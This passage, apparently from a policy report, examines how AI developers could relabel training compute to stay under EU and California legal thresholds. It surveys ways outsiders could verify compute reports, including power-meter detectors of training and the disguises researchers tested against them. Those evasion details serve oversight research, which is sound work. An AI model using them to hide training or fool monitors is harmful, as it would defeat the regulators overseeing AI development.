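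Suppose that widening the audit from the federal third of a town's revenue to all of it would triple the cost to $3.6 million and prevent displacement completely. The wide audit would then save the full $6 million, for a net benefit of $2.4 million. The narrow audit has a higher net benefit if its offset rate is below 40 percent. If the true losses are four times larger, the wide audit is better once the offset rate exceeds 10 percent. This example leaves out any reduction in theft already taking place in the other two-thirds of revenue, which would also favor the wide audit.

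More checks also create problems and expenses that don't appear in an audit agency's budget. In Brazil, audits led officials to spend less, and some health services got worse. Hospitals under Medicare's audits had to pay for software and staff. A wider audit extends such burdens to people who reported honestly, and may lead them to choose whatever is easiest to defend.

An agency could instead audit the same categories more often or press for heavier penalties. In simulations by Avis and colleagues, a 10 percent rise in the probability of an audit reduced corruption by 14.6 percent among first-term mayors and 9.3 percent among second-term mayors. A 10 percent rise in the legal costs of corruption reduced it by about 9.8 percent. Heavier penalties require fewer additional auditors than more frequent audits do. However, the simulations don't include an unaudited category that mayors could shift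 corruption into. If there is one, heavier penalties in the audited category also give mayors a stronger reason to use it.

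## Where could misreported AI compute move, and what should the count include?

In the European Union and California, the developer of a large AI model takes on legal duties once the calculations used to make the model pass a set total. The developer therefore has to decide which calculations count, much as a company decides which costs to deduct when calculating core profit. The evidence from taxes, public spending and company accounts applies to AI compute only by analogy.

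### What compute is and why laws count it

An AI model consists largely of numbers called parameters, which determine how it responds to an input. During training, chips run data through the model and adjust the parameters to improve its responses. Running the model to get an answer is called inference. Training and inference both take compute, which developers usually count in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as adding two numbers.

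Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip for AI work, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, it would take about 1,000 years to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so developers use thousands of chips at once. Developers can estimate the training compute of many language models by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data, then by six. A model with 300 billion parameters and five trillion training tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 10% below the EU's threshold.

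Heim and Koessler give several reasons for using training compute in law. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. Developers plan their training runs in advance, so they know roughly how much compute a model will take before anyone can test what it can do. Companies that rent out chips can check the amount without seeing the model. Compute also costs money, so a high threshold spares small developers. They recommend compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve closer examination.

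EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The 2026 amendments left this threshold unchanged, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which gives the law as of 27 July 2026. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines.

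The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out the detailed counting rules. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission had not yet requested formal technical standards for general-purpose models.

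California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The count covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of data, and in reinforcement learning a model learns from scores for its answers. Most of the duties apply only if the developer also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

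*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) also lists New York's RAISE Act, then a bill, among the laws and drafts that tie duties to cost or compute.

### One calculation, several headings

A chip does the same arithmetic whatever the result is for. Suppose a model writes 1,000 solutions to maths problems. If customers asked for them, the compute went on serving users. If the developer wants to train another model on them, it went on producing synthetic data, which is training data made by a model. If researchers only want to see how many are right, it went on testing. Under the EU guidelines, compute used to produce synthetic data normally counts towards the threshold, but compute used for serving users or testing doesn't.

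The table compares the guidelines with the rules that Casper and colleagues propose. Some entries in the last column follow from their general principle rather than from an explicit rule.

| Heading | EU guidelines | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | Counts | Counts |
| Later training by the same developer | Counts | Counts, unless it only reduces risk |
| Private synthetic data | Counts | Counts |
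| Publicly accessible synthetic data | Exempt | Exempt, with an exception for the developer's own recent releases |
| Parameters taken from another model | Their training counts | Exempt if openly available |
| Training a teacher model | Exempt | Counts |
| Training a model that scores answers | Exempt | Counts |
| Exploratory research | Exempt | Unclear, but the developer should explain its choice |
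| Testing | Exempt if purely diagnostic | Exempt if it only reduces risk |
| Serving users | Outside the count | Outside the count |

In distillation, a smaller model learns from the outputs of a teacher model. The guidelines exempt the compute used to train the teacher but count the compute used to produce its outputs, unless those outputs are publicly accessible. Casper and colleagues supported the Commission's earlier draft partly because it counted the teacher's training compute, which the final version does not.

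The guidelines are stricter about rejected data. If a model writes 100 sample texts and the developer trains on the best ten, the developer must count the compute for all 100, because it needed the full set to find the best ones. But the compute for a failed experiment in producing synthetic data is exempt if the developer throws the results away.

Discarded training runs are harder to classify. The guidelines exempt compute that improves a model only through what people learned from it. A failed run that teaches engineers to choose better settings seems exempt. But if the engineers restart from a partly trained version, the compute that produced its parameters contributes to the final model and should count.

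Many of these distinctions depend on purpose, which outsiders found hard to check in Chile's emergency purchases and the Indian nurses' field duties. A developer has relabelled compute if it records the compute used to generate synthetic data as research, knowing that it will train a model on the data. Moving compute into an exempt category also has a larger effect than moving it into another counted category, because exempt compute is left out of the total.

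The rules also differ between thresholds. The EU generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. For models without systemic risk, only compute that directly changes the parameters counts as training compute, so compute used to produce synthetic data is left out. That compute is included when the developer works out whether the model has passed 10^25 FLOP. California's definition, as Orrick summarises it, doesn't mention synthetic data, which leaves room to argue about whether preparing the data is part of the training run.

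### A model near the threshold

Suppose a developer uses 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP for main training, 0.25 × 10^25 for generating private synthetic data and 0.15 × 10^25 for later training. The model exceeds a threshold of 10^25 FLOP only if the count includes the synthetic data or the later training.

| What the count includes | Total (10^25 FLOP) | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Main training only | 0.90 | No |
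| Main and later training | 1.05 | Yes |
| Main training and synthetic data | 1.15 | Yes |
| All three | 1.30 | Yes |

Under the EU guidelines all three count, so the developer has to notify the Commission. Leaving out only one of the smaller items wouldn't bring the model below the threshold. That would require excluding at least 0.3 of the 0.4 used outside main training.

An audit that checked only the main training run could therefore cause the kind of displacement described in the model of an agent with a target. In this invented case, the developer wants to report no more than 1.0. It first understates all three lines, and then an auditor makes it correct the largest one.

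| 10^25 FLOP | True amount | First report | After the audit of main training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Synthetic data | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Later training | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Reported total | 1.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Missing from the report | – | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Misreporting on the main training line falls by 0.2, while misreporting on the other two lines combined rises from 0.1 to 0.3, so the offset rate is 100 percent. The audited line is now exactly right, but the regulator still doesn't learn that the model is above the threshold.

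Heim and Koessler argue that a compute threshold will be hard for developers to get around, because a model trained with less compute is usually less capable and so less risky. The argument holds for a developer that actually uses less compute, but not for one that performs 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP and reports 0.3 × 10^25 of it under an exempt heading, because relabeling compute doesn't make the model less capable.

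The best-known example of a low count is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek produced for a widely quoted $6 million. Casper and colleagues point out that the company partly distilled V3 from a more powerful model, DeepSeek-R1, and that the figure leaves out the compute used to train R1. A figure for one model's training can be accurate and still mislead about the cost of the whole project. The example shows how much depends on the counting rule, but not that a developer knowingly gave a regulator a false number. Without such a case, the expectation that misreporting would move between categories rests on evidence from other fields.

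The analogy is also weaker because an Ecuadorian firm saved tax on every dollar of profit it hid, whereas a developer gains from a lower count only if that brings the model below a threshold. A developer whose model used 20 × 10^25 FLOP would keep its EU duties even if it left 0.3 × 10^25 out of the report, and one whose model used 0.2 × 10^25 doesn't need to hide anything. The incentive to underreport should be strongest just above the threshold, as with the Czech contracts that bunched below a value limit.

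A count below the threshold may also be an honest mistake. The Commission accepts estimates with an error margin of 30 percent of the reported figure, so a developer could report 1.0 × 10^25 when the true amount is as high as 1.3 × 10^25, the full total in the example. The developer still can't choose whichever number is convenient, because the estimate has to reflect its best judgement and the developer has to document its assumptions. But an outsider who later finds that the amount was 1.3 × 10^25 can't tell from the gap alone whether the developer misreported or made an honest mistake.

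### Which headings would better rules close?

Casper and colleagues propose seven principles for counting cost and compute. The broadest is that a developer should count all the money and compute it used to develop the final system, even if the final model could in theory have existed without some of it. Developers could then no longer leave out compute by classifying it under teacher models or discarded runs. They would also have to count recomputation, in which a chip repeats a calculation because storing the first result would take too much memory. The EU guidelines exempt recomputation, although the chips perform the extra work.

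Compute spent on a teacher model could matter most. Suppose a developer spends 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP on a teacher, 0.1 × 10^25 on producing private data with it and 0.3 × 10^25 on training a smaller model. The smaller model's count is 0.4 × 10^25 under the EU guidelines and 2.4 × 10^25 under Casper and colleagues' rule. The teacher is above the EU threshold, so the developer would have duties for it after putting it on the EU market. But a regulator looking only at the smaller model's EU count would see nothing unusual.

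Two of the principles exempt some compute from the count. One exempts openly available resources that a developer obtains for free, because their records are often poor and anyone can use them anyway. A developer could exploit this by publishing a half-finished model and then leaving its compute out of the count for the finished one. To prevent this, Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators still count anything the developer released shortly before the project, for example within the previous six months.

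The EU guidelines close this route for models by counting the compute used to produce any parameters a developer builds on. But they exempt the compute used to generate synthetic data once that data is publicly accessible, because developers may be unable to tell synthetic data from other public data.

The other exemption covers work that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests. If that work counted, a developer close to the threshold would have a reason to skip it. In the example, if 0.05 × 10^25 of the later training compute served only this purpose, the total under this principle would be 1.25 × 10^25. The EU guidelines count all compute that directly changes a model's parameters, so the total under them would still be 1.3 × 10^25.

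Many kinds of training make a model both safer and more capable, so developers could relabel compute under the safety heading, much as purchases in Chile seem to have shifted to the "emergency" heading. Casper and colleagues would require developers to justify each exemption in a form an auditor can check.

They also want an itemised report that lists each activity's purpose, any open resources it used, how its number was calculated and the reason for any exemption or estimate. Exempt categories would remain, but auditors could see the work reported under them. If a developer's research line grew from 0.1 to 0.4 while its synthetic data line shrank from 0.3 to zero, an auditor could ask why.

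An EU notification has to give the estimated total compute to two significant figures and describe the estimation method. A total of 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP doesn't show how the developer divided its work. Developers also have to keep more detailed compute records, which the Commission's AI Office can request.

Allowing estimates keeps developers from leaving a line blank when they lack exact records. A developer that pays for answers from another company's model usually doesn't know how much compute they took, but it can estimate this from the price. Casper and colleagues would allow such an estimate if the developer explains its reasoning.

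Regular updates to the thresholds and counting rules are meant to deal with categories that don't exist yet. For instance, a count that includes only a model's own training run can be badly incomplete if the model was trained by distillation. Casper and colleagues suggest reviewing the rules as often as every three or six months. Frequent changes could also cause problems, because a training run takes months to plan and carry out, so a developer may start under one rule and finish under another.

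The remaining principle is to have separate thresholds for cost and compute, with either one enough to trigger the duties.

### Money and energy alongside compute

Cost and compute usually rise together, but a developer can trade one for the other. Generating synthetic data takes a lot of compute but costs much less than paying people to write text, which takes almost no compute.

The next table gives the rough rental cost and energy use of the compute in the example. It assumes chips with the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, running at half that speed, as the Commission does in its own examples. It also assumes that each chip rents for $1.80 per hour, which Heim and Koessler call optimistic, and draws one kilowatt, including its share of the cooling.

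| Heading | Compute (10^25 FLOP) | Days on 20,000 chips | Chip rental | Energy (million kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main training | 0.90 | 10.5 | $9.1 million | 5.1 |
| Synthetic data | 0.25 | 2.9 | $2.5 million | 1.4 |
| Later training | 0.15 | 1.8 | $1.5 million | 0.8 |
| Total | 1.30 | 15.2 | $13.1 million | 7.3 |

Now suppose the developer drops the synthetic data and 0.1 of the later training, and pays people $15 million to write examples instead. The compute falls to 0.95 × 10^25 FLOP, below the threshold, while the cost rises to about $24.6 million. The developer hasn't misreported anything, but its model may be just as capable. A second threshold at $20 million would still cover the model if the law required exceeding either threshold, but not if it required exceeding both.

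California's legislature tried the stricter condition in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill's main test required more than 10^26 operations and a cost above $100 million. The bill calculated that cost from the average market price of cloud compute, so paying people to write data would not have raised it. The cost condition exempted cheaper models but gave no independent check on the operation count. SB 53 also combines two conditions for most duties, but the second is the company's revenue, which does not depend on how the developer labels its compute.

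A cost threshold also needs rules for what counts. Casper and colleagues exclude human labour from their definition of development, yet their argument for two thresholds relies on the high cost of human-written data. The standard would have to state that payments for such data count, or developers could reclassify spending as exempt labour.

Measuring compute by cost is most useful when a developer buys a service from someone else, because the invoice records the price even if nobody knows how much compute the supplier used. The invoice is less informative if the supplier belongs to the same corporate group, because the group can set whatever price suits it. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of compute a dollar buys from AI chips doubles about every 2.1 years. At that rate, the $13.1 million of rented chips in the example would cost about half as much two years later, so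 larger and larger models would fall below a fixed cost threshold.

Energy use can serve as a further check. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists both energy consumption and computational resources among the things developers of general-purpose models must document. To convert kilowatt-hours into FLOP, an auditor needs to know which chips the developer used, because an older chip may use far more electricity than a newer one for the same calculation.

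Neither measure shows what a calculation was for, so neither shows whether the developer recorded it under the right heading. If the developer records the synthetic data as research, it still pays the $2.5 million and uses the 1.4 million kilowatt-hours. These figures can help an outsider establish total compute, just as cash payments helped establish total hospitality spending in Chinese companies.

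### Is a full count worth the trouble?

Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, called pre-training. In their 2024 figures, fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to a model's pre-training compute, and at most about 14 percent, except for one small robotics model. Developers may fine-tune the same model many times, and other companies adapt it further. Measuring every version again would be a heavy burden and would change the total only slightly. The known statistical link between compute and performance also concerns pre-training.

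Heim and Koessler's rule would put the example model at 0.9 × 10^25, below the threshold, and would create a large exempt category. They note that improvements after pre-training can raise a model's capabilities as much as five to 20 times more training compute would. They would deal with this by testing the finished model. But a compute threshold determines which models are tested, so a model that falls below it because most of its gains came after pre-training might never be tested. The case for a simple count is also weaker if later training takes a larger share of total compute than it did in 2024.

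The Commission tries to limit the burden by treating the original developer differently from other companies. It counts all further training by the original developer, or on its behalf, as part of the same model. A company that adapts someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original, which is about 0.43 × 10^25 FLOP for a model trained with 1.3 × 10^25. An independent company could therefore add 0.4 × 10^25 FLOP without taking on those duties, but the same training would count in full if the original developer did it. Casper and colleagues would treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer, so that they could not split a project to stay below a threshold.

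Itemised reports require staff to record the purpose of work that used to need no label, and competitors could learn from the reports how a company builds its models. Casper and colleagues acknowledge both the regulatory burden and the security risk, and leave it to regulators to weigh them against the benefits.

Shared work is difficult to count even for an honest developer. Suppose a data set that took 0.25 × 10^25 FLOP to produce helps train two models, and one of them took another 0.85 × 10^25 FLOP for its own training. If the full data set counts towards each model, this model's total is 1.1 × 10^25, which exceeds the 10^25 threshold. If the developer divides the data set equally between the models, the total is 0.975 × 10^25, which doesn't. The EU's general rule is to count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, which suggests using the higher total. But that rule counts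 the data set twice, once for each model, so adding the two models' totals would overstate the company's compute use.

Research compute is even harder to assign to a single model, because a new technique may help every model a company trains afterwards. Casper and colleagues accept that some cases will remain unclear. A written rule for dividing shared work would at least stop a developer from choosing, for each model, whichever method gives the lowest total.

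Even a perfect count of training compute may be a poor measure of danger. Heim and Koessler describe it as a "very crude proxy for risk". More compute usually makes a model better at predicting its training data, better prediction usually makes it more capable, and more capable models are usually riskier, but each link has exceptions. Better techniques also let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If pre-training becomes less important to a model's capabilities, the count will become a poorer guide to risk.

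The EU's threshold is already under some strain. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany were pressing in July 2025 for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. The following April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. A study for the Commission's research centre in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) recommends reviewing the threshold regularly. Raising it to 10^26 would remove any reason to understate the compute in the example, but would give the developer of a model at 1.3 × 10^26 the same reason.

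Two rules make the EU's compute threshold less decisive. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, although its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. A developer with a harmless model therefore has an alternative to underreporting compute. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, so a developer that leaves compute out of the count can't be sure of avoiding the duties.

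## How could an outsider verify a compute report?

An outsider can use a developer's chips, electricity records and finished model to estimate how much compute the developer used in total. This has to be an estimate because calculations leave nothing behind to count after a training run. The outsider can then check whether the reported uses add up to the estimated total. This check is called a reconciliation, and the part of the total that no reported use accounts for is called the unexplained residual.

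Most research on verifying compute reports concerns treaties between states that don't trust each other. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that many of the same methods would work within one country, where a government can demand records and punish falsification.

### Adding up the chips

Total compute is the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed, their utilisation (the average share of that speed they achieve) and the time they run. For example, a developer might run 10,000 chips for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, with each chip achieving 40 percent of its peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second.

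10,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

If this estimate is 5 percent off, the error is 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. A training run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is about six times that, so if a developer left one out of its report, the gap between the estimate and the report would be too large for measurement error to explain. With ten times as many chips, a 5 percent error would be larger than the run and could explain the gap.

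| Chips | Total over 90 days | 5% error | Error large enough to cover a 10^25 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 32% |
| 100,000 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 3.2% |

The largest developers are therefore the hardest to check in this way. Reconciling the accounts monthly instead of yearly helps if the errors are random, because months that are too high partly offset months that are too low, but not if the estimate is 5 percent too low every month.

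The European Commission's 30 percent tolerance for each model's estimate would also be too loose for a reconciliation. If the report understated every use of the 10,000 chips by 30 percent, it would omit about 0.7 × 10^25 FLOP even though each line was within the permitted margin.

### The nuclear material balance

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, relies on a similar calculation. If a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 8,000 and ships 7,900, it should have 600 left. If inspectors find 594, six kilograms are unaccounted for.

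The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as enough that it can't rule out a bomb. In a plant this size, a 1 percent error in measuring what comes in is 80 kilograms. The same problem arises with 100,000 chips, where a small percentage of a large total exceeds the amount that matters. The agency therefore supplements its accounting with seals, cameras and inspections.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) treats the nuclear verification system as a possible guide for AI, but compute is harder to audit than nuclear material in two ways. Inspectors who doubt a reported amount of plutonium can weigh it again, but they can't remeasure past chip use, so they have to rely on records made at the time. Inspectors can also measure whether uranium is closer to reactor grade or weapons grade, whereas chips look the same whether they were used to train a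 model or to answer customers.

### Why a matching total doesn't prove the labels

The next table covers the model from the previous section, which used 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP that counts towards the EU threshold. In this example, the developer used its other chip time for exempt research and serving users. In the second column, the developer has recorded 0.3 × 10^25 FLOP of the model's compute as research.

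| 10^25 FLOP | True use | Reported use |
|---|---|---|
| Main training | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Synthetic data | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Later training | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Exempt research | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Serving users | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| All uses | 3.05 | 3.05 |
| Total estimated from the chips | 3.11 | 3.11 |
| Unexplained residual | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Counts towards the threshold | 1.30 | 1.00 |

Both versions leave a residual of about 2 percent, so an outsider can't distinguish them by reconciliation. The developer subtracts its exempt uses from total compute to get the count for the threshold, much as a firm subtracts its costs from revenue to get profit. In Ecuador, firms that had to raise their reported revenue to match the tax authority's figure raised their reported costs by almost as much. By analogy, if developers couldn't misreport total compute, they would have more reason to overstate their exempt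 uses.

Reconciliation is still useful because the 0.3 has to appear under some heading, where an auditor can ask what the research was. But this works only if the report covers everything the chips were used for. An EU notification gives the total for one model, so an auditor can't reconcile it with a company's chips without knowing how much compute went to the company's other models, research and customers.

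The kinds of evidence an auditor might use cover different parts of the problem.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves to the developer's word | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | How many chips of each type there are | Any chips not on the list, and what the chips did | Proposed |
| Cloud provider's records | Chip-hours for each customer | The purpose, and any use of other chips | Providers already collect them |
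| Power meters | Whether chips were active, and a rough limit on the work | The exact amount and the purpose | Meters exist; researchers have measured the limit on one type of chip |
| Workload classification | Whether the work looked like training | Which model it was for | Tested on single chips and in simulations |
| Recomputed training steps | Whether the declared run produced the model | Work outside the declared run | Researchers have tested parts |
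| Tracing of training data | Where the data came from | Data with a false but believable origin | Proposed |

### How many chips, and how busy?

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out an early and detailed scheme for checking large training runs, starting with an inventory of advanced AI chips. A few companies make nearly all of these chips, so governments could record who owns each one from the factory onwards, and inspectors could compare serial numbers with that record. By 2023, however, companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of them, and Shavit warns that governments may be unable to find many of these. A developer could therefore account correctly for its listed chips while training a model on unlisted ones in another building.

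If a developer rents its chips, an outsider can check its report against the cloud provider's records, much as a tax authority checks a return against records from customers and banks. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), providers already record chip-hours, chip types, power and network use for commercial reasons. These records are most convincing when the provider has no stake in the total the developer reports. They are less useful for checking a developer that owns its data centres or spreads its training over several providers, each of which sees only its own share.

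The hardest number to establish is utilisation. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, write that it can be anywhere from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the work, the chips and the software. They suggest that an auditor work backwards from the declared calculations to the chip-hours these should have taken:

chip-hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × utilisation)

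The 10,000 chips in the example provide 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. The model's 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP require 9 million of them at 40 percent utilisation, or 12 million at 30 percent. If an auditor assumes 40 percent, an honest developer that managed only 30 percent will appear to have 3 million chip-hours unaccounted for. Assuming 30 percent for everyone would avoid that false alarm, but a developer that achieved 40 percent would then have 3 million chip-hours to use for anything, enough for about 0.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

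Baker and colleagues would assume a high but achievable utilisation and help honest developers reach it, perhaps with compensation. They admit that this means handing over technology, which may be unwelcome between rival states. They also note that training often reaches about half of a chip's theoretical maximum already, which limits how much extra work a developer could hide by using more efficient software.

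An honest report can also show less compute than the chips performed, because the EU count leaves out recomputation. If repeated calculations add 20 percent to a run that counts as 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, the chips perform 1.2 × 10^25. Unless the report lists the repeated calculations separately, they will look like hidden use.

### What a power meter can show

An auditor might be able to check a compute report with an electricity meter, because every calculation uses electricity. The meter can sit on the supply cable, outside the developer's chips and software, so its readings are harder to falsify than a chip's own logs. The auditor would multiply the energy used by the number of calculations the chips perform per unit of energy to estimate the total.

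The energy a chip uses per operation depends on the precision of the arithmetic, the chip's speed and voltage, and the numbers it multiplies. The same amount of electricity can therefore support very different amounts of work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses measurements on Nvidia A100 chips to calculate how much undeclared work could be consistent with a power record. The paper expresses this as a share of what the chips could do at full speed in the declared kind of arithmetic.

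The share was 116 percent in the worst case. It can exceed 100 percent because chips perform some kinds of arithmetic faster than others. It fell to 5.9 percent under the strictest conditions considered, which include letting the auditor rerun the declared work under the observed conditions.

If those shares applied to the 10,000 chips in the example, the meter alone could miss 9.0 × 10^25 FLOP over 90 days, nearly three times what the chips did at 40 percent utilisation. Under the strictest conditions, it could miss 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the compute of a run at the threshold. With 100,000 chips, it could miss the compute of several such runs even under those conditions.

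These are upper limits. Kimpson and colleagues combined the values that would help a cheater most, although a real chip may not be able to reach all of them at once. But they also assumed a perfect meter and that the declared work really ran, which an auditor would need to check in some other way.

Electricity meters are fairly easy to add. Baker and colleagues point out that a few ordinary ones can measure a whole data centre's electricity use, while measuring each chip precisely may mean redesigning the servers. Measuring the whole site is less exact, because the auditor has to subtract the electricity used by cooling and other equipment. Inspectors would also have to look for unmetered cables and generators.

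### Can a meter tell training from other work?

A chip's electricity use reveals more about the kind of work it is doing than about the amount. During training, the current rises and falls as the chip alternates between processing data and updating the model. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports 930 five-second recordings of the current that one Nvidia H200 chip drew while running 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. A program trained on these recordings distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. An improved version detected training at least 99 percent of the time under three of the four methods the researchers used to disguise it as inference.

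That approach needs examples of forbidden work, including disguises that nobody has thought of yet. In the method Kimpson (2026) tested in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, the auditor instead records only work the developer has declared, and the monitor raises an alarm whenever the current looks different. In 23.4 hours of recordings from a single chip, the monitor found all 188 periods of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

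One false alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably. But if the rate held for 10,000 chips, auditors would receive about 1,100 false alarms an hour, so they would have to combine the signals from many chips or investigate only the alarms that persist.

The monitor also depends on an accurate first recording. When Kimpson left a permitted activity out of that recording, the monitor raised alarms almost continuously during the activity, so an auditor would notice the mistake. When the recording included some forbidden training, the monitor could miss later training without any sign of a problem. An actual audit would therefore depend as much on the people who supervise the first recording as on the meter.

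A third study, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), simulated the power readings of a whole data centre because the researchers had no measurements from a real one. When thousands of chips there train in step, the power changes about once a second. The detector found at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs in a single five-minute observation, and it gave a false alarm in 1 percent of observations without a large run. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a data centre with no large run would set off about three false alarms a day.

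Combining a day's observations reduced false alarms to about one in a thousand days and caught most of the simulated runs that the researchers had tried to disguise. The most effective disguises made training considerably less efficient in small experiments. But the detector responds to a regular cycle, which some honest work also has.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted in April 2026 that no published study had measured false alarm rates for detecting training from power use. Later studies have begun to measure them, but only on single chips and in simulations.

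Even a perfect detector would leave much of the labelling problem unsolved. A meter's readings should be nearly the same whether a chip is generating synthetic data or answering customers, and an exempt research run looks like any other training. A detector helps most when a developer reports training as something very different, such as customer service.

### Repeating part of the training

Shavit's scheme can link a chip to a particular model. At random moments, each chip would save a copy of the part of the model it holds in memory and compute a hash of it, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the copy. The developer would keep a transcript of the training run, including the training data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.

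Inspectors would then choose chips at random and read the hashes. For each hash, the developer would have to produce the matching copy and transcript. Repeating some of the steps in the transcript should produce nearly the same parameters that the chip saved. If it does, the inspectors know which run the chip took part in and can work out how much compute that run needed.

An outsider doesn't have to inspect every chip, because finding one that holds evidence of an undeclared run is enough. If 1 percent of a developer's chips hold such evidence, 230 random inspections have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one. If only 0.1 percent do, it takes about 2,300. Small runs on large fleets therefore take the most inspections to find.

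Shavit estimated that monitoring ten million chips worldwide for runs of about 10^25 FLOP would take roughly 232,000 chip inspections a year, or 232 inspectors checking 1,000 chips each. For comparison, the IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. That many chip inspections would guarantee a 90 percent chance of detection only for runs that reach twice the target. To have the same chance of catching the example model at 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, inspectors would have to set the target at 0.65 × 10^25 FLOP and check about 50 percent more chips.

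Nobody has built the full system. The chips would need software that the developer can't replace, and many older chips lack the hardware for it. Shavit also found no straightforward way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modeling, and concluded that some chips would have to be exempt for now. The exempt chips would then form a category that gets less review.

Repeating a calculation can also give a slightly different result, because computers round their results and the order in which they add numbers can change the last digits. Baker and colleagues list six causes of such differences when a model answers questions and propose a remedy for each, such as using whole numbers. They expect exact repetition to be feasible in this case. For training, they report that random variation in some experiments was small compared with the signs of cheating, but reliable tests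 for code or data designed to fool the check are still an open problem.

### Starting from the finished model

Recomputation confirms what a developer declared about a run. An auditor could look for work the developer recorded under the wrong heading by starting from the model's training data. Baker and colleagues suggest taking a random sample of the data and asking the developer to show where each piece came from. The developer could point to its place in a large public collection, name a supplier who confirms the sale, or produce the program that generated the text.

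Suppose the sample implies that 2.5 trillion tokens of the training data came from the developer's own model with 500 billion parameters. Producing a token takes about two FLOP per parameter, so the data took about:

2 × 500 billion × 2.5 trillion = 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP

That is the 0.25 × 10^25 in the example. If the developer reported only 0.05 × 10^25 for synthetic data, the auditor has found a gap that checking the chips or the electricity could not reveal. The estimate is a minimum because it leaves out text the developer generated and rejected. The auditor measures what the compute produced, much as Olken's engineers dug into the road instead of reading the receipts.

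The method depends on honest information about where texts came from. Baker and colleagues warn that a supplier could collude with the developer, and that an outsider may struggle to confirm a text's origin. The method also can't trace research that left no data or parameters in the finished model, though this matters less for the threshold because the EU rules exempt much of that research.

Staff can explain what a job was for, which no instrument records. Baker and colleagues note that large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of employees, and suggest showing each of them the declarations about their own work. An engineer might recognise that a job listed as research generated the model's training data.

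The Indonesian villagers had a personal reason to check wages, but an engineer who notices a wrong label loses nothing by keeping quiet and may be fired for reporting it. Baker and colleagues therefore discuss private interviews, legal protection and rewards. They consider evidence from employees the quickest kind to put in place, but its value is uncertain if a company tells each employee very little or can count on their loyalty.

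### Checking without exposing secrets

An auditor who can see the training data, code and parameters could leak them, and they are worth far more to a thief than the records in an expense audit. A developer may therefore have good reasons to refuse a check even if its count is right. But if refusal is easy to excuse, developers with false counts could also use it to avoid detection, much as the Indian nurses could claim field duties that no one could verify.

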